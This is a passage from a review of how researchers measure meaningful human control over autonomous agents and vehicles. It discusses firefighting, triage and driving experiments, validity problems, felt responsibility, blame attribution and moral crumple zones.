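Before judging how much control there was, the experts wanted to know why an operator who missed a decision had not realised that it was morally sensitive. Suppose the robot decides by itself to search the east wing first, although there may be children in the west wing, and the operator does nothing. The robot may never have reported the children, so the operator could not have known about them. It may have reported them in a long list of messages that the operator had no time to read. Or the operator may have read the message but lacked the experience to see that the order of the search was a moral question. The log would show the same miss in all three cases, but only the last calls for more training. One expert said that in the first case the operator should not be held responsible, and that the question is then whether the designer is responsible or there is a responsibility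 gap.

Several experts pointed out that meaningful control can come from the designer instead of the operator. One argued that there is still meaningful human control if either of them can influence the situation in a meaningful way. This view fits the original cascade better than the firefighting version, because the original scores everyone who might be in control, while the firefighting version scores only the operator. A final score of 0 for an operator would show only that the robot's behaviour cannot be traced to that operator, not that it cannot be traced to anyone.

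Two experts also rejected the assumption that operationalising a concept means quantifying it. The truck convoy case supports them. Calvert and colleagues identified the missing control by describing who could do what in the last 1.5 seconds, and a score would have added little. Numbers are more useful when a researcher is comparing many operators or several versions of a robot.

The study is a small basis for general conclusions. It involved only one group of experts and no firefighters, and the researchers did not measure any operators. One researcher coded the discussion, although Verhagen and colleagues argue that their method aims for a rich interpretation, not agreement between coders. The researchers also wrote the statements and used their own earlier ideas to guide the coding, so it is not surprising that the themes resemble the statements. The experts might have raised different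 issues if the researchers had simply asked them how to recognise control.

### Combining questions, counts and interviews

Verhagen and colleagues set out to find a purely quantitative method, but after the focus group they proposed a mixed one. In it, an operator supervises a simulated robot in a burning office building and communicates with it through a chat box. They keep the four steps of the cascade but add evidence from the simulation to the assessor's scores.

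The assessor scores operational control in advance, based on how the design divides the work, and combines that score with the operator's report of how much control they felt they had.

For involvement, the assessor again gives a score in advance and combines it with a measure of *situation awareness*, which is how well the operator perceives and understands what is happening and anticipates what will happen next. The researchers measure this with the *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT). They first work out what the operator needs to know to do the job and write questions about it. Then they pause the simulation at random moments to ask the questions, and the share of correct answers is the situation awareness score.

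In the office fire, the operator might be asked how many victims the robot has found, whether the smoke is spreading towards those victims, and which exit the smoke will block first. These questions cover perception, understanding and prediction in turn. The operator doesn't know when a pause will come, so they can't prepare for it.

Verhagen and colleagues use the same technique to measure the operator's understanding of the robot, but ask about the robot itself, such as why it kept the last decision and what it will do next. They measure the operator's ability to interact with the robot by the hit rate and the true discovery rate. For moral responsibility, they interview the operator after the simulation and count how many outcomes followed firefighting guidelines, such as not sending people in when it is hot enough for materials in the building to ignite by themselves. In the interview,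 they can also ask why the operator missed particular decisions.

This is a clear improvement on asking an assessor for four numbers. An operator may sincerely believe that they understand the robot, and a few questions during a pause can show that they don't. If the awareness questions show that an operator did not know about the children in the west wing, the interview may reveal why.

However, some of the links between the evidence and the scores are weak. Situation awareness is a doubtful measure of involvement, since someone can follow a fire closely on a screen without contributing anything. Compliance with guidelines may not reflect moral understanding either, because even a careless operator would have a perfect record if the robot refused to let anyone enter an overheated room. Measuring compliance also uses outcomes as evidence, although the experts had just warned about relying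 on them.

Pausing the simulation may change what the researchers are trying to measure. An overloaded operator gets a rest they wouldn't get in a real fire, and a question about smoke near the exits may prompt the operator to watch the exits from then on. Researchers could check for this by running some simulations without pauses and comparing the hit rates.

The interview about responsibility has its own difficulty, because people may feel less responsible in a simulation where nobody can get hurt. Suryana proposes that operators of automated vehicles will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. If that also holds for firefighting, a low score might be due more to the safety of the laboratory than to the design of the robot.

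More fundamentally, Verhagen and colleagues do not explain how to convert the results into scores from 0 to 5. Suppose an operator answers 70 per cent of the questions about the robot correctly. An assessor who divided the percentage scale into six equal bands would give this a 4. Another, who thought anything under 90 per cent was dangerous in a fire, might give it a 1. Because the cascade keeps the lowest score, the strictest conversion could determine the final result. Verhagen and colleagues also give no rule for combining the hit rate with the true discovery rate, or a score given in advance with one from the simulation. Researchers could still compare two versions of a robot's explanations fairly, as long as they fixed the same rules for both before seeing the results.

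For a first study with participants, Verhagen and colleagues planned to measure the ability to interact with the robot by the hit rate alone. This would fit the view of the two experts who cared less about false alarms, but a participant who took over every decision would get a perfect score. Verhagen's experiment followed in 2025.

Verhagen and colleagues designed the method for one kind of firefighting team and doubt that all of it would transfer to other systems. They think the interviews would work anywhere, and that researchers could use the awareness questions and the two rates with drivers of automated cars if the simulation included mistakes by the car. But the experts' tolerance of false alarms should not transfer, because a firefighter who takes over a routine decision usually loses a little time, while a driver who brakes hard on a motorway for a hazard that isn't there may cause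 a crash.

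## What have experiments that measure control found?

Three research groups in the Netherlands have tried to measure meaningful human control while people work with a machine. One group simulated a hospital, one a burning building and one a country road. All three compared ways of sharing the work between human and machine, but each counted something different as control.

### Triage with too few beds

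Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to play a doctor in a pandemic. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds and were arguing about who should get one. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and the participant had to send each one to intensive care (three beds), to a ward (six beds) or home. The participants had no medical training, but they had a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines and could use their own judgement where the guidelines gave no answer.

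Everyone played four rounds, the first of them alone. In the other three, which came in random order, they worked with a software agent in one of these ways:

- the agent gave information and advice, and the participant decided;
- the participant assigned some patients to the agent and decided on the rest;
- the agent decided on every patient, using the guidelines and the participant's stated values.

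Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three components. *Subjective control* is how much people feel they control what the team does. *Normative control* is the ability to make the team follow the rules of an outside authority, such as medical guidelines. *Moral control* is the ability to make the team act on the person's own moral values.

To measure normative control, the researchers asked an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience to judge in advance which decisions about each patient would follow the guidelines. To measure moral control, they asked participants whether a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession should count. They scored each decision +1 if it fitted the participant's answers, −1 if it went against them and 0 otherwise.

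| Component | What the researchers measured | Did it differ between rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Ratings of overview, time pressure and the decisions made | No significant difference |
| Subjective | Contentment with four of the decisions, shown again afterwards | No significant difference |
| Normative | Share of decisions that followed the guidelines | Yes |
| Moral | Fit between decisions and the participant's values | No significant difference (p = 0.09) |

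Only normative control differed between the designs. Overall, 54 per cent of decisions followed the guidelines. Teams did best when the human and the agent divided the patients, next best when the agent gave advice, and worse when the agent decided alone.

Van den Bosch and colleagues give no effect sizes for these differences, but we can estimate them from the t values. Dividing t by the square root of the number of participants gives the average difference between two designs, in standard deviations of that difference across participants. The effect is very large between dividing the patients and leaving them all to the agent, at 8.37 / √21, or about 1.8. It is about 0.6 between taking the agent's advice and leaving everything to the agent.

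However, compliance was lowest when participants worked alone, although not significantly lower than when the agent decided alone. This complicates using compliance to measure control, because the solo round had no machine that could take control away. Van den Bosch and colleagues could argue that people who can't apply the rules under pressure lack normative control even without a machine, but then the measure can't distinguish control lost to an agent from skill that participants never had. Everyone also played the solo round first, so lack of practice may explain part of the result.

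The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant might sensibly send a very ill but fit patient to the ward to keep the last intensive care bed for someone sicker. Van den Bosch and colleagues think some participants may have done this to help more patients overall, but the measure would count it as a failure to follow the guidelines.

The moral control scores averaged close to zero in every round, between −0.22 and 0.12. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame this on how they asked about values. They think blunt questions about marital status or age don't make people reflect as a real dilemma would.

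This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent used the same answers. It gave each patient 1 to 3 points for severity of symptoms, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness and the four social factors. Suppose a participant favoured older people, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian of 28 with moderate symptoms and low fitness would score 1.2, and the agent would send him home. A married nurse of 62 with the same symptoms and fitness would score 2.6, which is enough for a ward bed if one is free. When this agent decided on every patient, the average moral control score was −0.14. Because the agent was built to apply people's stated values, a score below zero probably means that the measure is flawed. Severity and the shortage of beds may have determined most decisions, leaving the social factors little effect.

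Van den Bosch and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the answers to other questions that their measures of subjective control can detect differences between designs. When the agent decided alone, participants reported less *moral load*, the burden of making moral choices. They also liked the task less and found it less believable than when the agent gave advice (effect size 0.41) or shared the patients (0.32). The difference in moral load is relevant to anyone who thinks a person should feel the weight of a decision about someone's life. But people can dislike a task or find it implausible without feeling less in control of it.

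The ratings of subjective control also have problems. Participants reported feeling in control, but some told the experimenter they worried about whether they had done the right thing. Participants also rated a statement that "my decisions" had distributed care well, and they could agree with it even after a round in which the agent had made all the decisions. With only 21 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the designs felt the same.

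### A firefighting agent that hands over decisions

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman tested a revised version of their cascade method on 72 people, mostly aged 25 to 34. Each participant supervised two software agents in turn as the agents searched a simulated burning building with 14 offices. As in the researchers' earlier proposal, each agent passed the participant any decision whose predicted moral sensitivity, here on a scale from 0 to 6, exceeded a threshold. Participants could also take decisions back from the agent or hand it their own.

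The predictions came from formulas that the researchers had fitted to ratings by 54 other people. One formula covers whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim. It starts at 6.47 and subtracts 0.05 for each minute left before the building may collapse. It also subtracts 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire.

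The two agents scored decisions with the same formulas but passed them to the participant above different thresholds, 3.5 for the less autonomous agent and 5.0 for the more autonomous one. Suppose it is too hot and the victim is far from the source. With 60 minutes left, the score is 3.47 and both agents decide by themselves. With 40 minutes left, it is 4.47, so only the less autonomous agent passes the decision on. With 20 minutes left, it is 5.47 and both do. In the experiment, the less autonomous agent passed on 71 per cent of decisions and the more autonomous agent 19 per cent.

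The researchers also divided participants into three groups that received different explanations. In every group, both agents described the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group received nothing more. Another also saw how much each feature, such as the temperature, had contributed to the prediction. The third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

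Control was not a single rating in this experiment. Verhagen and colleagues converted five measures to a scale from 0 to 1:

- how much control participants felt they had, based on seven statements about matters such as time pressure and comfort with decisions;
- their awareness of the fire, from questions during two pauses;
- their understanding of the agent, from questions during the same pauses;
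- how often they responded correctly to the agent's division of decisions;
- how morally responsible they held themselves and the agent, from two questions.

The lowest of the five became the participant's control score. The effects on this score and the other main measures were as follows.

| Measure | With the less autonomous agent | With explanations of consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Control score | Higher (effect size 0.26) | No significant effect |
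| Share of the agent's allocations left unchanged | Higher (0.63) | Lower (0.34, for type of explanation) |
| Stated agreement with the allocations | Higher (0.33) | No significant effect |
| Trust in the agent's morality | Higher (0.36) | No significant effect |
| Trust in the agent's ability | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The average control score was only slightly higher with the less autonomous agent, at 51 per cent, than with the more autonomous one, at 47 per cent. Participants answered eight questions about each agent, so one more correct answer would raise their understanding score by 12.5 points, more than three times the gap between the agents. Understanding determined the final score in 39 per cent of cases, more often than any other measure.

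Part of the gap follows from how Verhagen and colleagues defined a correct response. They treated 4.2 as the right threshold because the people who rated the situations became uncomfortable with a machine deciding above that level. The more autonomous agent kept decisions up to 5.0, so participants had to notice those between 4.2 and 5.0 and take them back. The less autonomous agent handed participants every decision above 3.5, so they could respond correctly by leaving its allocations alone. Incorrect responses set the final score in 19 per cent of cases with the more autonomous agent and 1 per cent with the less autonomous one.

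It is still reasonable to say that people have more control if they don't have to catch a machine's mistakes. But the scoring was partly based on this assumption, so the experiment gives only limited independent evidence for it. The threshold also came from the same survey as the agents' formulas, so a flaw in the survey could affect both the score and the agents.

Participants were poor at catching the decisions that the more autonomous agent should have passed to them. They took back only 27 per cent of those rated 4.2 or higher, which is in effect the hit rate for this agent. The average control score looks much better because the measure of correct responses also counts leaving routine decisions alone as correct. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the agents differed in how much they delegated. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the other and 5 had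 no preference.

Explaining the consequences led participants to take back more decisions. With the more autonomous agent, these participants took back more as moral sensitivity rose above about 4.1, but the other two groups showed no such trend. In interviews, people who had seen the consequences often gave human responsibility as a reason for stepping in. One said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

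The type of explanation was nevertheless only weakly associated with what participants did with each decision (Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1). The statistical test also treated every decision as independent, although each participant made many, so the result may look more certain than it is.

People who saw the consequences took back more decisions, but their control scores did not rise. The breakdown of the scores suggests why. In this group, incorrect responses set the final score less often than in the other groups, but a weak feeling of control set it more often. Verhagen and colleagues think that the extra decisions put more demands on people. Because the lowest measure sets the final score, those demands could cancel out the gain.

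Verhagen's doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), includes this experiment and describes the method as a way to assess whether meaningful human control is present. Verhagen and colleagues call the scores of 47 and 51 per cent "moderate", but the scores cannot show whether such control is present without a pass mark, and the experts in the focus group had rejected having one.

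### A car that steers at a motorcyclist

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, Ashwin George, Lucas Suryana and colleagues studied whether drivers' feelings of control match how they drive. The 24 participants, mostly students and academics in Delft, wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way road. Participants could steer but not brake, and they had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles.

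Each participant drove once without automation and eight times with it. On every automated drive, the automation failed without alerting the driver and steered the car towards a motorcyclist, and the participant had to prevent the collision.

On four of these drives, participants used *haptic shared control*, in which the driver and the automation both acted on the wheel throughout, so the driver could feel which way the automation was steering. On the other four, they used *traded control*. The automation stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, and gradually resumed once the driver had stopped doing so for more than a second.

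After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to provide. These five covered whether drivers had enough control, whether the car understood them, whether they understood the car, whether they and the car were working together, and whether they felt responsible. The other two were about safety and trust.

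George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the five ratings and what drivers did.

| Rating | What they expected to go with a higher rating | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| I had enough control | Faster reactions, less steering force, fewer reversals of the wheel, smoother driving, more time before a collision | *Slower* reactions; no link with the other four |
| The car understood me | Less conflict at the wheel, fewer takeovers | Less conflict; no link with takeovers |
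| I understood the car | Less conflict at the wheel, fewer reversals | No link |
| We were working together | Less conflict at the wheel, less steering force, fewer reversals, fewer takeovers | No link |
| I felt responsible | More takeovers, more deviation from the car's planned path | No link |

The only confirmed prediction was that drivers felt better understood when they and the automation pushed against each other less (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). With 15 tests, we would expect about one false positive at the usual cut-off of p = 0.05, but this result is probably not due to chance because it would pass even if the cut-off were divided by 15.

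It is less clear what this result shows about control, because the car did not understand the driver. It followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance and did not adapt. George and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that designers could make drivers feel understood by tuning the forces at the steering wheel. A high rating would then show that the car was comfortable to steer, but not that it responded to the driver's reasons, as the tracking condition requires.

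Drivers also behaved differently with the two kinds of steering. With shared control, they reacted sooner, used a lower maximum force, kept more time between themselves and a collision, and made more takeovers. George and colleagues had predicted these four differences, along with four others that they did not find, such as smoother driving.

The largest differences are hard to interpret because the researchers measured the two modes differently. Reactions were 1.33 standard deviations slower with traded control. However, a reaction began when the driver pushed against the automation in shared control, but when the driver gained authority over the steering in traded control. The researchers also counted takeovers differently. The difference in time before a collision does not have this problem, but it was smaller (0.35 standard deviations).

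Drivers rated shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. George and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they had not predicted them and did not correct for the number of tests. Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, to about the same degree. The researchers had told them beforehand that the automation might make mistakes and that they had to intervene, which may have been enough to make them feel responsible. George and colleagues note that people may accept responsibility in this way even when the system makes it hard for them to act on it.

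### Why did slower drivers feel more in control?

Drivers who reacted later to the motorcyclist tended to report more control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). George and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they consider two explanations.

One possible explanation is complacency. Drivers who felt in control may have relaxed and so noticed the danger later. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster with shared steering. This argument is not conclusive, because their statistical model already accounted for the type of steering. The link between feeling in control and reacting later is therefore not simply a difference between the two modes. Drivers could react faster overall with shared steering and still react later on the drives when they felt most in control.

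The other explanation is that a larger correction may feel more like control. A driver who reacts early may need only a small movement, while one who reacts late has to turn the wheel harder. George and colleagues connect this with research on *sensory attenuation*, in which people perceive their own actions as weaker than they are. A driver might hardly notice making a small, early correction.

Their data give this second explanation little support. The same model included the driver's maximum steering force, which had no detectable link with feeling in control (p = 0.67). However, they took the maximum over the whole drive, so it may have occurred while the driver was overtaking a car. A better test would measure the force each driver used to avoid the motorcyclist.

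A third possibility is that the result is due to chance. Unlike the result about conflict at the wheel, it would not remain statistically significant after a correction for 15 tests. The timing of the measures also differs, since the reaction took place at one moment and the rating covered a drive of about 100 seconds. George and colleagues suggest that future studies track how drivers' perceptions change during a drive.

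The result still matters for anyone who wants to use drivers' ratings of control as a safety measure. If it holds up, a carmaker that chose designs only by how much control drivers reported could end up with cars whose drivers react later. George and colleagues accept that feeling in control does not show that a person is in control.

The failure to confirm most of the predictions is weaker evidence. A sample of 24 people could easily miss a modest link between ratings and behaviour, and the study measured each property with one to three short statements. The drivers had also been warned about mistakes and met a dangerous motorcyclist on all eight automated drives. They may therefore have come to expect trouble, and someone who has used a reliable car for months might react differently.

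### Using a robot and watching one

Another experiment in Verhagen's dissertation also found a gap between how people experience control and what they achieve. It compared two ways of operating a small robot that searched for victims in a mock building. With *teleoperation*, the operator steered with a joystick while watching a camera image that was blurred to imitate smoke. With TEAMS, the robot proposed three destinations and explained them. The operator chose one, and the robot drove there by itself.

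Four people tried both systems for up to 15 minutes each. All four said that TEAMS gave them more control and made it easier to exercise, although two disliked having to choose from only three destinations. They crashed a median of 0.5 times with TEAMS, against 3 with the other system. But they explored a median of only 37.5 per cent of the rooms, against 87.5 per cent, and found fewer victims. A fire chief who cared mainly about finding people quickly might prefer the other system, even though these operators felt they had less control over it.

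Verhagen then showed recordings of both systems to 26 other people, who were not experts. Sixteen said that teleoperation looked easier and more intuitive and gave the operator more control. The viewers also rated teleoperation better on workload, situational awareness and usability. A firefighting expert who watched the same videos preferred TEAMS because of their experience steering robots by camera in poor visibility.

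Verhagen concludes that non-experts' ratings of videos are a poor substitute for trying such a system. The contrast is large, but it rests on four users and one expert. The videos also ran at 1.6 times normal speed, which may have made the busier TEAMS screen look harder to follow. Even so, the difference is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask people to judge someone else's control or responsibility from a video or written story.

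### Can the results be put side by side?

In all three main experiments, at least one measure of control was better when people took a more active part. Triage teams followed the guidelines more often when the human made some or all of the decisions with an agent's help than when the agent decided alone. Firefighting participants had higher control scores with the agent that asked them more often. Drivers gave better ratings to the car they steered together with the automation. However, the measures differ too much to support the conclusion that more involvement means more control.

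| | Triage | Firefighting | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 72 | 24 |
| What counted as control | Feeling in control, following guidelines, acting on one's own values | The lowest of five scores for feelings, knowledge, behaviour and responsibility | Ratings based on design properties, compared with driving behaviour |
| Comparison | Advice, divided work or an agent that decides alone | An agent that passes on many decisions or few | Steering together or taking turns |
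| Main difference | Following guidelines | The lowest score | Ratings and some measures of behaviour |

Applying one group's approach to another group's data changes the conclusions. The triage designs would show no clear difference if judged by whether people felt in control, as in much of the driving study. The two firefighting agents would look alike if judged by results, as with the triage guidelines, since participants rescued between 82 and 100 per cent of the victims and did about equally well with both. If control were judged by behaviour in dangerous moments, the low share of decisions that participants took back from the more autonomous agent would matter more than its average control score.

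The surveys also mix control with workload. Both the triage and the firefighting surveys included questions about time pressure and keeping an overview. An agent that gives people more decisions also gives them more to do, so it can lower this part of the score. That seems to have happened in the fire simulation, where a weak feeling of control determined the final score in 26 per cent of cases with the less autonomous agent and 12 per cent with the more autonomous one.

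Verhagen found a similar conflict in a separate search-and-rescue experiment with 72 people. When the human and the agent depended on each other more, people were more aware of the situation but had a higher workload, and the team performed worse. In the cascade, better awareness would raise one of the five measures, while the higher workload could lower another. A researcher who reported only awareness would see an improvement in control that the full score might not show.

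George and colleagues argue that their approach covers both tracking and tracing, while the firefighting method of Verhagen and colleagues measures only tracing. This is true of the theory behind the questions, but George and colleagues asked drivers whether they *felt* that the car understood them, and some agreed even though the car could not understand them. The firefighting participants had to answer factual questions about their agent, which is better evidence of understanding. The driving study handles behaviour better, because it keeps ratings and actions separate and so can reveal when they disagree.

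The three experiments treated even similar-sounding measures differently. All three asked people about responsibility, but Van den Bosch and colleagues counted the answer towards moral load, not control. Verhagen and colleagues made it one of five scores that could limit control. George and colleagues compared it with takeovers and found no link. Averaging the three experiments' effect sizes would therefore be meaningless.

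Verhagen's dissertation proposes that researchers share adjustable simulations and describe their studies in a common format, instead of building a new task for each study. This would help with differences between tasks, such as having seconds to avoid a motorcyclist but minutes to search an office. It would not resolve differences between the measures. To check whether the design that scores best on one measure also scores best on the others, researchers could use all three sets of measures with the same participants in one simulation. In the triage task, for example, they could add questions about what the agent will do next and ratings of whether it understood the participant.

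## What would show that a measure really captures control?

Researchers can't check a measure of meaningful human control against a known value, as an engineer can check a new thermometer by seeing whether it reads zero in melting ice. If a supervisor of delivery robots scores 3 out of 5, nobody can look up how much control she really had and find that the score was too high.

Researchers may struggle to agree on a reference case because the competing interpretations of control imply different ones. Suppose the supervisor can stop any robot within a second but has no idea what the robots can detect. Someone who equates control with the power to intervene would expect a good measure to give her a high score. Someone who relies on tracing would expect a low score, because she does not understand the system. Someone who relies on tracking would first need to know whether the robots make way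 for ambulances.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same difficulty with attributes such as intelligence. They ask about a measure's *construct validity*, the degree to which it captures the concept it is meant to capture. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for attributes that have no single definitive criterion. Researchers ask whether a pattern of evidence supports their interpretation of a score, rather than comparing the score with a true value.

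On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test. A firefighting operator's hit rate may be good evidence of whether the operator catches a robot's mistakes but poor evidence of whether anyone can be held accountable for those mistakes.

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to validity. One is that a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, as the hit rate doesn't measure whether the operator understood the decision. The other is that scores depend on something the test isn't meant to measure, as in the triage experiment, where participants could lose points for saving the last intensive care bed for a sicker patient.

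Researchers usually check that different measures of control agree with each other and do not merely track something else, such as workload or how much people like the machine. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods differ, because a cheerful participant may give high marks on every questionnaire. But even agreement between different methods can mislead. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, drivers felt better understood by the car when they and the automation pushed against each other less, although the car was only following a recorded path.

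### The same score in two domains

Messick also counted generalisability as an aspect of validity. A measure might work well in a fire simulation and still give scores that researchers can't compare with scores collected in a car. If a driver and a nurse both rate their control at 7 out of 10, the driver may be comparing the car with driving by hand, while the nurse may be comparing the software with last year's version.

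Researchers could test whether a control rating means the same thing in two domains by making the same change in both. For example, they could give drivers and nurses half the time they need to respond, then twice the time they need. If the extra time raised drivers' ratings from 3 to 7 but nurses' ratings only from 6 to 7, a 6 would mean something different in each domain.

Even if scores from two domains were comparable, they would not show that control was sufficient in both. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that someone overseeing an autonomous vehicle may need to stay vigilant for long periods, while someone overseeing hiring software may need training in ethical reasoning. A single score for both people would hide what each lacked. Until researchers have made comparisons across domains, it is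 safer to compare two designs for the same task than to compare control in a car with control in a hospital.

### Can felt responsibility stand in for control?

Responsibility is a tempting proxy for control because theories of meaningful human control link the two and researchers can ask about it in one question. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when software narrows their choices.

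The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather, and sounded an alert. Ten seconds later the participant saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine videos the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

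People with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, but the latter three groups did not differ significantly. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

The result is more troubling for anyone who wants to measure control. No action could have prevented the last crash, so none of the four groups had any control over it. Yet people who had picked from two or more actions felt more responsible for it. The feeling seems to have depended on whether they had made a choice, not on whether the choice could have changed anything. However, the groups with a choice had also made more mistakes in the earlier videos, which may have led them to assume that the last crash was their fault too.

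Feelings of control can also depend on how reliable the machine is. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports three experiments that measured people's *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects. It fell as the level of automation rose, but it was higher when the automation was more reliable. If control means the power to intervene, reliability should not have changed the rating, because a more reliable machine gives its user no new power to intervene. But a supporter of tracking could say that a machine which more often does what people want really is under better control.

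*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators. They decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They did one block of trials without AI support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced their decisions. The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI. Their reports may have been accurate, since part of the decision was no longer theirs.

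The experiment also included an implicit measure of agency, which does not ask people directly what they feel. A common one uses time perception. *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* explains that when an action is voluntary, people judge it and its effect to be closer together in time than they really are, and that a shorter estimate indicates a stronger sense of agency. Among the cadets, implicit agency rose in the morally difficult situations, while reported responsibility fell with AI support. A researcher therefore could not replace one measure with the other and expect the same findings.

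### Can other people's judgments stand in for it?

Operators have more reason than outsiders to excuse or flatter themselves, but outsiders may know little about what the operator could have done. Researchers usually study outsiders' judgments with vignettes, short written stories that differ in one or two details.

*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two such experiments. In the first, 260 people read about a hospital AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. Depending on the version, a person approved each decision (in the loop), stepped in only when necessary (on the loop), or had no part in decisions once the system was running (out of the loop). Participants held the nurse who operated the system about equally responsible in the first two versions, but their ratings of the nurse were very different in the third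 (effect size above 1.39). Ratings of the hospital's IT staff and board also changed in the third version (above 0.73).

The participants may have been right to treat approving and supervising alike, although people who draft rules put a lot of weight on the difference. A nurse who approves every case in two seconds may have no more control than one who watches and can step in. The participants missed something important only if approving gave the nurse more control than supervising.

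In the second experiment, a harder test, another 520 people read versions in which the system either satisfied or violated the tracking and tracing conditions. Violations changed how much responsibility participants gave to the IT staff and the board, although the effects were small (partial eta squared of 0.021 and 0.034, or roughly 2 and 3 per cent of the variation). They did not significantly change how much responsibility participants gave to the nurse, even though, according to the theory, an operator of a system that fails both conditions may not be properly responsible for what it does.

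*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern for driving. Each of 250 people read one of five stories in which a car suddenly prompts its driver to take over, the driver fails to, and the car crashes. In one story the driver had been attentive. In the other four the driver had been distracted for a short or a long time, either by choice (looking for a podcast) or because their mind had wandered.

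Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. On a 100-point scale, they rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness, and they rated drivers with less awareness as less able to avoid the crash. But these ratings of ability had no significant effect on how much they blamed the driver. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones. Some of this is reasonable, since someone who browses podcasts at the wheel is responsible for that decision, as a drunk driver is for driving drunk. But participants put about as much blame on drivers whose minds had wandered, and they did not shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer.

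Blame can even change when the person's job stays the same. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no indication of which member caused it. They assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of blame out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, although both kinds of team had the same task. This happened even when participants had to imagine being the human member. They may have reasonably assumed that a person can overrule software more easily than a colleague, but this was not stated in the descriptions.

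People do take control into account when they assign responsibility. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control. But people seem to respond to large differences, such as whether a human has any role at all, and much less to whether someone with a role had the time and knowledge to perform it. Those finer differences are the ones a designer needs to measure.

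### The moral crumple zone

In some accidents, blame falls on the nearest person rather than on those with the most control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system's reputation but harms the person.

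One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that plant managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began and had kept the reactor running.

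The operators did make the accident worse. They had the authority and the means to turn off the pumps, but lacked the information to know that they shouldn't. The same combination occurs in software companies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an engineer who has permission to cancel a program's release but can't see the records that would show a reason to cancel it. The guide says that when people lack authority, information, tools or time, responsibility tends to follow "proximity rather than control".

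After the fatal crash of Uber's test car in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats the driver as a moral crumple zone. The driver had been distracted and may have deserved some of the blame, but the car's design also contributed to the crash, so the driver could still have received more than a fair share.

If a researcher used blame to measure control, a system with a moral crumple zone would score high on human control because it had a scapegoat. Measuring blame and control separately and looking for gaps between them would be more useful. If people in a job get much more blame than their time, information and authority can justify, the job needs to be redesigned or the blame needs to go elsewhere.

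### Good outcomes that come from luck

An operator can do nothing and still get a good outcome by luck. The experts in the firefighting focus group gave this as a reason not to judge control by outcomes, although outcomes seem more objective than feelings or blame. The best reply is to measure whether outcomes depended on the operator over many cases, rather than whether they were good.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, devised a measure of this kind. It uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain something is. If X is what the person does and Y is what the machine recommends, the person's share of responsibility is

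H(X|Y) / H(X)

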